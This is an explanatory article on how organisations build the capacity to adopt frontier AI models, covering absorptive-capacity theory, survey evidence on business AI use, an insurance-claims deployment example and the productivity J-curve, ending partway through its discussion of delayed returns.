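# Absorptive capacity of organisations for deploying frontier AI models

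## What absorptive capacity is

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge or technology, take it in and use it. Management scholars developed the idea around 1990, largely to explain how firms benefit from research they have not done themselves. It applies to artificial intelligence because a few companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and almost every other organisation has to get them from outside. These models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and other data to respond to input from users or other programs. How much of their capability is put to safe use depends partly on the models and partly on the organisations that adopt them.

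The investment bank Goldman Sachs is an example. The AI company Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends requests to the model and gets answers back. It markets this access to financial firms for use in trading platforms, risk systems and client checks. A firm can buy access in a day, but Goldman had been working for six months with Anthropic engineers embedded in its technology teams when its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, described the project to the broadcaster CNBC. According to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, the work was still "in the early stages", and Argenti expected a launch "soon" but gave no date.

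The bank was building agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending payments. It wanted them for trade accounting and for vetting and onboarding clients. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Lets AI Agents Do Accounting and Compliance Work* reports that Goldman was still testing them, so this was a pilot and the agents were not yet in production, meaning regular use by employees or customers. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* adds that the bank paired the agents with rule-based systems and human oversight. Some of the six months presumably went on software work that any new system needs, and the only account of that period is the bank's own. Still, a contract with Anthropic could not supply knowledge of how Goldman reconciles a trade, or staff who knew when to distrust the result.

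### Why prior knowledge matters

The standard definition of absorptive capacity comes from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which describes it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it, and apply it to commercial ends. For a bank with a new AI model, recognition means seeing that the model could reconcile trades. Assimilation is slower, because the bank must learn which trades the model gets wrong and why, and get that knowledge to the people who need it. Application begins when the settlement desk depends on the model.

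Cohen and Levinthal argued that all three abilities rest on prior related knowledge. They start with individual memory, which stores new things by linking them to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. Brief exposure is not enough. They cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who concluded that a learner who drops one type of problem before reliably mastering it carries little over to the next.

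An organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its members' capacities, because knowledge has to pass from the people who first encounter it to the people who can use it. This requires some shared language, and enough variety among the staff that somebody can make sense of knowledge from an unexpected source. Many firms rely on gatekeepers, specialists who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal thought it better to expose many people to new knowledge when technology changes fast and nobody knows where in the firm that knowledge will prove useful. They also doubted that a firm could simply buy the capacity by hiring staff, engaging consultants or acquiring another company, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and needs, and people learn it only by working there. Goldman's arrangement, which places the vendor's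 engineers among its own, looks like an attempt to combine knowledge of the technology with knowledge of the firm.

Existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to acquire, so absorptive capacity builds on itself, and firms that lack it fall further behind. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use what the field produces, however valuable it is. Its people no longer know enough to recognise a new opportunity, so their expectations don't change and they see no reason to invest. If they do notice the opportunity, they need more effort to reach the same level of understanding because they missed the earlier steps. This can happen even if everyone in the firm acts rationally. Cohen and Levinthal mention the makers of electromechanical calculators, a number of which left the industry when electronics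 arrived.

Their formal model has a simple structure. In slightly simplified notation:

new technical knowledge = own R&D + γ × (spillovers from competitors + knowledge from outside the industry)

Here γ is the absorptive capacity, the share of outside knowledge that the firm manages to use. R&D (research and development) produces knowledge directly and also raises γ, especially where learning is difficult. Because γ multiplies outside knowledge, a firm with a γ near zero gains almost nothing from even a large increase in that knowledge.

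The model predicts that firms will spend more on R&D where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which laboratory managers rated the relevance of eleven sciences on a seven-point scale. They took basic science to be harder to absorb than applied science because it is less targeted to a firm's needs. An extra point of relevance for a basic science went with R&D spending that was higher by about 0.19 per cent of sales, while an extra point for an applied science went with spending that was lower by 0.08 per cent of sales. Computer science counts as applied, but its effect resembled that of some of the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal attributed this to the speed of the field, since a firm needs a larger staff to keep up with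 a field that moves faster.

These results support the claim that firms spend money to be able to learn. They do not bear directly on lockout, since a snapshot of industries over three years cannot show a firm falling behind and failing to catch up. The theory also gives a reason to doubt that lockout applies to AI. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation fully contained in a piece of equipment to spread faster than one that demands expertise of its users, and they gave "user friendly" computers as an example. Where outside knowledge takes no special expertise to use, a firm's own R&D adds nothing to its capacity. A chat window that answers questions in plain English takes almost no special expertise to use, while an agent in trade accounting takes a great deal.

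### Potential and realised capacity

A firm can be good at taking in knowledge but bad at using it. Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive Capacity*, account for this by separating potential capacity, which covers acquiring and assimilating outside knowledge, from realised capacity, which covers transforming and exploiting it. A firm with only potential capacity pays for knowledge and sees no return, as Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009) point out in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, while a firm with only realised capacity may earn well for a time and then be stuck with outdated skills. A company that runs one AI pilot after another but puts none into production has potential capacity without realised capacity.

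Potential and realised capacity also seem to have different causes. In 2005, Volberda and a different set of colleagues published a study of a large firm with many units. Job rotation, shared decision-making and contacts across departments went with higher potential capacity, while realised capacity depended more on close ties among employees and on how the firm taught newcomers its ways of working. Todorova and Durisin argued in 2007 for dropping the division and going back to the component abilities, partly because assimilating knowledge need not come before transforming it. A firm may have to change how it thinks before it can take in something new. For AI deployment, the distinction is useful mainly as a warning against treating licences and trained staff as use.

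Most studies measure absorptive capacity with a stand-in, such as R&D spending or the number of scientists a firm employs, which is why Volberda and colleagues call the measures "rudimentary". Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) had already warned in *Absorptive Capacity* that the number of papers on the subject was growing faster than knowledge about it. In *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006) reviewed 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that scholars had reified the concept, taking it for granted and no longer examining the assumptions behind it.

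Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the concept more strongly. *The capacity to innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018) combined 241 studies and found that absorptive capacity strongly predicts innovation and knowledge transfer, and affects financial results only through those two. But the pooled studies still rely on stand-ins such as R&D spending. Cohen and Levinthal themselves say that R&D produces innovations directly as well as helping a firm absorb other people's, so a correlation between R&D spending and innovation doesn't separate the two effects. *In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) recommends measuring separate dimensions instead: a firm's effort, its existing knowledge, and the processes by which knowledge moves around inside it. That seems right for AI in particular, because a hospital or an insurer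 may have no research department, and its R&D budget would reveal very little about whether it can run an agent safely.

### What is different about a frontier model

Cohen and Levinthal had in mind firms that absorb findings. Once an engineer understands a result in materials science, the firm keeps that understanding for as long as it keeps the engineer, and the result stays true. Organisations usually rent frontier models, paying to use a model that runs on computers belonging to the vendor or a cloud company. Their staff cannot inspect the model's inner workings, but they can shape the harness, the software that gives the model instructions and context and controls which tools it can call. Much of what an organisation learns about using a model ends up in the harness, in the wording of an instruction or the choice of which records the model sees.

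The vendor also replaces the model periodically, and what staff have learned about one model's behaviour may not hold for the next. This fits poorly with a theory in which learning accumulates. Cohen and Levinthal did allow for fast-moving fields, but in their account how much old knowledge helps depends on how far new findings build on earlier ones. Whether experience with one model helps staff use the next is an empirical question.

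Unlike conventional software, a frontier model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its wrong answers may sound fluent and confident. An organisation therefore has to test the model on its own cases to learn where it fails, because the documentation is a poor guide. Agents add a further difficulty because they act. An engineer who misunderstands a research paper mostly loses time, but an agent with access to a ledger can post a wrong entry and then base its next ten steps on it. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent may access or change, a decision that has no equivalent in the 1990 theory.

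### When AI does some of the learning

Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, argues that the literature has tacitly assumed for three decades that the learners are people, and that AI makes this assumption untenable. People learn by association, which ties them to fields they already know something about. The AI systems Pedota describes find statistical patterns in data. What they can learn depends on the algorithms and the volume, variety and quality of the data, and much less on whether the firm already has expertise in the field.

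Pedota derives four additions to the theory from a review of earlier research and 40 interviews at eight Italian firms that treat AI as a core asset. First, all the firm's data, its "data heritage", becomes part of the existing knowledge that helps it absorb more. Second, gathering and managing data becomes a separate kind of effort, which competes with ordinary research for money and time. Third, tacit knowledge, such as what an experienced production director knows but cannot easily put into words, can be encoded numerically in a model, where colleagues can use it, possibly even after the director leaves. The fourth addition is "cognitive duality", the capability to combine knowledge of the field with knowledge of AI, so that people can correct the system and use its output to question their own habits of thought.

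If this is right, AI might help a firm short of expertise escape lockout, while a firm short of data would fall further behind. Pedota expects early access to data and AI to widen the gaps between firms and between regions. The evidence is thin, though. All eight firms had fewer than 250 employees and sold AI as well as using it, and the interviews record what managers believe about their systems rather than measured gains in learning.

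Pedota's argument also fits poorly with the frontier models that most organisations use, because it relies on AI that retrains on the firm's own data. A rented model does not ordinarily retrain as a customer uses it. Instead, the harness fetches the relevant records from the customer's data and supplies them to the model at the moment of use. The knowledge then stays in the firm's files, which could be an advantage when the vendor withdraws the model.

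A rented model can still do part of the absorbing. It can read technical manuals, draft the code that connects it to a database and propose cases on which to test it. In Cohen and Levinthal's equation, this raises γ without the staff learning much, and it may be the strongest reason to expect organisations to absorb AI faster than they absorbed earlier technologies. But somebody has to judge the model's work. The chief technology officer of one of the firms Pedota studied said the danger begins when a company starts to trust its algorithm, because the market or the company's own processes may then shift and the algorithm may misread the change. A firm that has let its own expertise lapse will be slow to notice the error.

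### The working parts

For an organisation that deploys frontier models, absorptive capacity consists of six kinds of work. Integration connects the model to the organisation's data and processes, such as a bank's trade records and the systems that hold them. Permissions determine which data an agent can read and which kinds of action it can take, including whether it may post a correction or only propose one. Testing measures, before the system goes into production, how often its work on the organisation's own tasks meets the organisation's standard. Review checks work in use as fast as the agents produce it. Replacement swaps in a new model while keeping the rest of the application. Learning applies experience from all of this to the next decision, and is more useful the longer the lessons stay true. Weakness in one part can limit the others. For example, a bank gains little from an agent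 that passes every test if its managers will not let it post an entry.

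## How much organisations use AI now

Published figures on business use of AI measure four different things, which people often confuse. Access means an organisation has bought an AI tool or lets its staff use one. Any use means somebody there used AI at least once in a recent period. Breadth is the number of business functions and tasks in which people use it. Effect is the resulting change in output, cost or profit. Most surveys would have counted Goldman Sachs as an AI user while it was still testing its agents, because it already had access to AI and people there had used it.

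### Paying for AI and using it

Payments are the easiest sign of access to track. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense-management software, counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adopters was 55.9 per cent in September 2026. The data cover only the businesses in Ramp's sample, about 85,000 of them, although the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the share as more than half of all businesses. The data also leave out free tools and purchases that bypass Ramp, and a payment doesn't prove that anyone used the product.

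The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a better guide to how many businesses use AI. Every two weeks the Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses, drawn in rotation from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said yes, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent did, as Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026). Those figures cover only AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the rate rose to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording.

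The most detailed figures come from a supplement to the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was between 50 and 60 per cent. About 117,000 businesses answered the supplement, but the paper puts the response rate at only around 10 per cent, so the results could be biased if AI users were more or less willing than others to reply.

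Use has grown since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a national rate of 25.0 per cent for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3 per cent a year earlier. The survey's wording changed again shortly before that reading. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The national rate was 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2 per cent in the first with the new one, so the change seems to have made little difference overall.

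Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged six surveys to early October and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. The rate was slightly higher, at 23.3 per cent, for firms with one to four employees.

### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys from late 2025 found much higher rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the Census results with two of them. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asks executives about AI in general and about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. The table also includes the employment-weighted Census rate from Bonney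 and colleagues.

| What the rate counts | Survey | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | Census Bureau | 18% |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | Census Bureau | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% |
| Workers at firms that use large language models | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 54% |
| Workers at firms that use any AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% |

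Allen attributes the differences mainly to the surveys counting different things. Suppose one firm has 1,000 employees, ten of whom use AI, and nine other firms have ten employees each, none of whom use it. Then one firm in ten uses AI, 92 per cent of employees work at a firm that uses it, and fewer than 1 per cent use it themselves. Large firms also account for most employment in the United States, where firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of all firms but employ 56 per cent of workers.

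Weighting explains only part of the gap, because it raises the Census rate from 18 to 32 per cent, and the Atlanta survey's rate is 78. Allen suggests other causes. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture substantial use, and respondents may still read it that way, whereas an executive might count a few people drafting emails. Some Census respondents don't know what their colleagues do, and about a tenth admit this. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the survey of individuals for the share of workers who use it. The Atlanta figure is best read as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI at work.

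### Use that employers do not know about

Employees sometimes use AI before their employer adopts it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in their tasks at 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function. Each group included firms that were not in the other.

Such use is probably more widespread than firms report. Firms that reported AI use by their workers account for 41 per cent of jobs, but about 41 per cent of workers say they use generative AI at work. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used it, which no survey suggests. The comparison is rough because the two surveys cover somewhat different populations, but many firms seem either not to know what their employees do with AI or not to count it.

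Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed companies for its report *The GenAI Divide* (2025). Workers at more than 90 per cent of these companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 per cent of the companies had bought an official subscription. The sample was small and not random, and using a personal tool is not always against the rules. Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, since executives now report high rates, but accepts that it may remain a problem for organisations. An employee who pastes client records into a personal account bypasses any permissions, tests and review the firm has set up, and may never tell colleagues what they learn about the model's mistakes.

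### How far use spreads inside a firm

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of firms using AI had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions covered by the Census supplement. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52 per cent of these firms, followed by strategy and business development and then information technology. Production and distribution were among the least common. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 85 per cent reported its use for writing or editing, and 65 per cent used it for three or fewer tasks.

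Few firms seem to have reorganised work around AI. In the supplement's results for North Carolina, published by the state's Department of Commerce, 63 per cent of businesses that used AI had made no operational changes to support it. Only 16 per cent had trained existing staff, and the same share had introduced new workflows. Many workers also use AI infrequently. According to Allen, only 12 per cent of workers in November 2025 had used generative AI for their jobs every day in the previous week.

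Vendor records show much faster growth than the surveys. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) tracks organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations, between January 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI staff and two academics whom the company paid as contractors wrote the paper using OpenAI's internal data. They measured the product's output in tokens, the word fragments in which a model produces text.

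Total output, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output at organisations that had already adopted by June 2025 grew roughly fourfold. For every token produced in June 2025, about six more were produced in March 2026, three of them at these existing customers, so Chatterji and colleagues attribute about half of the growth to them.

This growth may not show that organisations learn to do more with a tool once they have it, because use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, however long they had been using the product. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something beyond the normal expansion after adoption affected customers broadly. A better product would have that effect even if no organisation became better at absorbing it. Token counts also rise when a model writes longer answers. The output came overwhelmingly from ChatGPT and similar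 tools rather than from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the growth is poor evidence about how well organisations deploy agents.

The study also looked at who was using the product six months after adoption, in a sample of 1,764 organisations and about 17 million messages. At the average firm, engineers and technical staff made up 11 per cent of weekly users, and executives, founders and partners made up 9 per cent. Early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. The people with the most practice therefore often don't decide where the firm deploys AI, so it is important that what they learn reaches the people who do.

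Listed American companies that have adopted ChatGPT Enterprise are much larger than those that have not. In 2024, the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with about $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. But larger adopters used the product less per employee. Chatterji and colleagues also found that adoption was more likely at companies that had built up more R&D by 2021, before the product existed. The same was true of accumulated selling, general and administrative spending, which economists use as a rough measure of investment in organisation and management.

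Cohen and Levinthal's theory of R&D would predict this. But large firms with big R&D budgets may also have more work that suits a chatbot. The link with administrative spending lost statistical significance when the analysis excluded technology and other R&D-heavy industries. Chatterji and colleagues warn against a causal reading. Some "non-adopters" may be customers of a rival such as Anthropic.

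### Effects on output

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of firms used AI, 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). The estimated average gain was 0.29 per cent, and executives expected a gain of 1.4 per cent over the following three years.

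Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, obtained higher figures from nearly 750 financial executives at about the same time. On average, these executives thought that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 per cent in 2025. The survey also asked separately how much AI had changed revenue and employment, which allowed a second calculation:

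implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

The average implied gain was 0.6 per cent, but at least three quarters of the firms had an implied gain that was zero or negative. The implied gain is zero if, for example, an executive believes that AI made staff 3 per cent more productive but changed neither revenue nor headcount.

Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably come later, and point out that the implied gain executives expected for 2026 was 1.8 per cent, the same as the gain they reported for 2025. Executives may instead be overrating what AI has done. Both figures rely on executives' judgement of what AI caused rather than on direct measurement, and the survey recorded answers in broad ranges such as 1 to 5 per cent.

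A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that businesses overestimated the growth of AI use in 2023 but predicted it well by late 2025, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The paper also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries.

In data from the Census supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions and tasks, and invested more in operations to support it, tended to perform better commercially. Deeper use may have improved their performance, but successful firms can also afford to experiment more.

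### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail

Many people have cited *The GenAI Divide* as showing that 95 per cent of AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit. Project NANDA based the report on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The research dates from the first half of 2025, so the findings concern tools that are now well over a year old. None of the three sources is a representative sample of companies or pilots.

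The report's breakdown does not support the usual wording. For AI tools designed for a specific task, 60 per cent of organisations had investigated one, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had successfully implemented one. The 95 per cent that had not implemented one successfully therefore includes the 80 per cent that had never run a pilot. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 50 per cent of organisations had run a pilot and 40 per cent had successfully implemented one, so four in five of those that ran a pilot succeeded.

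The report also defines success inconsistently. In one place it counts a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In another it requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and refers to returns measured six months later. Six months is a short time for a project like the one at Goldman Sachs. Few companies can isolate one tool's effect on their profits, yet the report treats the absence of a measured return as a return of zero. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report presents the group's own protocol as part of the solution.

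A more recent survey was less bleak. Benaich reports that the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in 2026, and 37 per cent said AI had at least some positive effect on their organisation's operating profit. The survey does not directly refute the NANDA figure, because it collected opinions about whole organisations, not results of individual pilots. *The GenAI Divide* suggests that, in a small and unrepresentative group of organisations, many more had looked at specialised AI tools than had got one working, but it does not provide a reliable failure rate for pilots in general.

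### Why low use is hard to interpret

Low use is a sign of weak absorptive capacity only if an organisation has work that the available models can do reliably. Among North Carolina businesses that did not plan to use AI, 63 per cent considered it not applicable to their business, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. Fewer cited a lack of knowledge (22 per cent), privacy or security (22 per cent), or a lack of skilled staff (6 per cent). The Independent Tribune, a local newspaper, reports that the state's results closely track the national ones.

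The financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues were more likely to blame the technology or their firms' lack of preparation. Of those whose firms had not invested in AI in 2025, 42 per cent thought the technology was too immature, 36 per cent said their workforce was not trained to use it and 36 per cent had privacy concerns. Only 21 per cent thought it did not apply to their industry.

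It is hard to know how much weight to give these answers. A roofing company that sees no use for AI may be right, but a firm in lockout, unaware of what it is missing, would also tick "not applicable". "Too immature" might reflect careful tests on the firm's own work, or only someone's memory of using a chatbot in 2023.

Comparing people who do the same work partly avoids this problem, because their need for AI and the quality of the models should be fairly similar. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers up to ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which they used generative AI for. They surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20 per cent, but no task exceeded 70 per cent. Bick and colleagues call this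 pattern "widespread but shallow".

Published predictions of which jobs AI could affect explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the prediction. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, possibly because of compliance and privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy used it more than predicted. This suggests that something besides the models' abilities limits use, although two people with the same task on paper may do quite different work.

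Bick and colleagues also found that experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, and that people who did some tasks where AI is common were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that workers make an initial effort to learn to use AI where the benefit is obvious, and then find it easier to extend to other work. Absorptive capacity builds on itself in a similar way, but this evidence is about individuals. An organisation still has to connect the model to its own data and processes before most workers can use it for more than drafting and looking things up.

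## Fitting a model into an organisation's data and work

Suppose a motor insurer wants an agent to handle small claims. A policyholder sends photographs of a dented door and a garage's estimate. A claims handler now looks up the policy, decides whether it covers the damage, sets the amount and orders the payment. A frontier model can read those documents and draft a decision on the first afternoon of a trial. Before the insurer can rely on the agent every day, it has to choose which claims the agent handles, write down the rules its staff follow, connect its data and old software, build the harness, redesign jobs around the agent and decide who is responsible for the result. These steps overlap, and a problem in a later step often means the insurer has to return to an earlier one.

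### From a trial to regular use

To choose a task well, the insurer needs to know where handlers spend their time and what their mistakes cost. It should end up with a bounded piece of work and a way to tell whether the agent has improved it, such as paying windscreen claims under £500 within a day. Managers tend to stop at the obvious uses, such as a customer-service chatbot or help with drafting emails, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

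The choice of workflow can decide how much a company gains from AI. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments at a large online retail platform that added generative AI to seven customer-facing workflows over six months in 2023 and 2024. The effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3 per cent, depending on how much the AI added to what the company already did. The models are now old, but because all seven workflows belonged to one company, differences in overall skill between companies cannot explain the range.

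The next step is to give the model the rules for deciding claims. The insurer's manual covers only part of how its handlers decide. A handler may also know that one garage pads its estimates, or that the company doesn't argue over small sums with a customer of twenty years. The model won't have this information unless somebody supplies it. This step therefore uses the manual, a set of past claims and a good deal of experienced handlers' time to produce instructions, worked examples and a list of cases that the agent must pass to a person.

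A common obstacle is that the company has no single set of rules. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* uses the term "process debt" for inconsistent ways of working that build up over the years. It describes a professional-services firm in more than 170 countries where the "same" process had dozens of regional variants. Somebody has to decide which variant is right before a model can follow it. One of the three people behind the idea is a marketing executive at Microsoft, which sells AI to such firms, but the problem will be familiar to many people who have worked in a large organisation.

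Staff may also prefer to keep what they know to themselves. In *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) reviewed 197 scholarly articles and ranked fear of displacement as the second most important individual factor in whether people accept and use AI, after trust. A handler who is valued for knowing the exceptions risks becoming easier to replace by writing them down. Retraining and a share in the benefits can reduce that fear, though how far staff can trust a promise of either depends on the employer's record.

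Recording decisions as they happen may be easier than asking experts to reconstruct them. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell describe a proposal for agents to keep "decision traces", which log the information they used, the policies they checked, any exceptions and who approved them. An ordinary claims file shows that the insurer paid £430. A trace would also show that a handler waived the excess, the part of a claim the customer normally pays, because the company had given the customer wrong advice. The insurer could have its handlers log such reasons for a few months before any agent decides a claim.

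The agent also needs the right records. The policy may be in one database, the photographs in an email inbox and the customer's earlier claims in the system of a company that the insurer bought years ago. Engineers have to connect the agent to these systems so that it can fetch the current policy and record its decision, with permissions that limit what it can see and change. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Pour Billions Into Enterprise Deployment* reports a survey in which 85 per cent of large companies called their data fragmented or only moderately integrated. That broad category could include many companies that are able to deploy an agent somewhere.

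*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) argues that fetching documents for a model at the moment of use shifts the problem of untidy data without removing it, because somebody still has to keep the sources accurate, indexed and closed to people who shouldn't see them. Even a model that can read almost anything can make mistakes if it is given the wrong document. If the harness supplies last year's policy, for example, the model can write a clear, polite refusal to a customer whose current policy covers the damage.

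The harness combines the rules and the connections, and its builders also decide when the model must stop and ask. They need past claims with known correct outcomes to test every change. This should produce an application that handlers can use, but many projects stall here because the application works for most cases and nobody can get it to work for enough of them.

The Spanish bank BBVA had this trouble with a tool for analysing credit risk. According to Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, the bank's team had worked on the tool for months when an engineer from OpenAI proposed a different design, which included agents that assess the output of other agents. Accuracy rose from below 60 per cent to 80 per cent. That is a large improvement for a change in the harness, if nothing else changed, but the tool still gets one case in five wrong.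 BBVA is a partner in OpenAI's deployment business, so it has an interest in the project appearing successful.

A good application saves little if the work around it stays the same. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days. A handler works on it for one hour, and the customer spends the rest of the time waiting for an assessor's visit and a manager's signature. An agent that cuts the hour to ten minutes barely shortens the wait. Something similar has happened in software development. The economist Mert Demirer explains in an MIT Sloan article that later stages requiring manual decisions can hold up the gains from AI coding tools.

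The insurer therefore needs a description of the whole process, including the waiting, and has to use it to divide the work differently. The agent might settle clear windscreen claims while handlers concentrate on disputes and checking. Managers have to give up some approvals, which they may resist. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell found that early negative experiences reduce employees' trust in AI, so an insurer that shows handlers a half-finished agent to get their opinion may need a long time to regain their trust.

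Many projects assign responsibility last, although it should probably come first. Management has to name a person who owns the process, can switch the agent off and answers for its decisions to customers and regulators. This requires no technology, but PYMNTS still lists unclear ownership, along with data quality, governance and budgets, as a primary barrier for between 46 and 63 per cent of executives at large companies.

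People are reluctant to answer for work they cannot check. AiNews' *OpenAI Deployment Company Makes Enterprise AI Deployment the Next Battleground* summarises an interview study of 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Four of the companies let agents do more advanced work in experiments than in production, because they could not reliably verify the output and trusted only human review as a safeguard. Seven of the 12 still used AI mainly as an assistant for individual tasks. The sample is tiny, but it shows that an organisation can have good reason not to use an agent that works in experiments.

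Costa combines similar steps into a model in which every AI initiative must pass six gates, from selecting an AI model to achieving a measurable business result. If 60 per cent of initiatives passed each gate, fewer than 5 per cent would pass all six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). This shows how moderate losses accumulate, but it is not evidence of how many projects fail. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, describes the pass rates as illustrative and uses the model to reproduce the doubtful claim that 95 per cent of pilots have no effect on profit. The calculation also assumes that the gates are independent. A company that is good at integration is probably good at governance too, so more of its projects would pass all six gates than the calculation implies.

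### Why the returns come late

All this work costs money before it brings any in. Economists call it complementary investment because it makes the technology much more valuable. It includes new processes, new products and staff skills, which are mostly intangible and which official statistics measure badly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how such investment can make a valuable technology look useless at first.

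Productivity is output divided by inputs, and the statistics miss something on both sides:

measured output = total output − new investment in intangibles

measured input = total input − contribution of the intangibles already built

Suppose the insurer has 100 handlers who settle 100,000 claims a year, and it takes ten of them off claims for a year to write down rules and test the agent. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims. The payroll still lists 100 handlers, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten have produced something valuable that nobody counts as output. The following year all 100 return to claims and, with the agent's help, settle 120,000. Productivity appears 20 per cent higher than at the start, and nobody counts the earlier year's work as an input. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping before it rises.

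Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the intangibles related to computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above the official measure at the end of 2017. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given combination of labour and capital. In the 2018 version of the paper, they found the corresponding effects of AI "small but growing". Both estimates cover the whole economy and predate frontier models.

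AI sellers can use the theory to explain away poor results, because a customer that has gained nothing from its spending may be at the bottom of the J. The theory therefore needs tests that follow individual firms. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran one for manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using surveys they designed with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021 and records on tens of thousands of businesses. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the study's index of AI use had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity.

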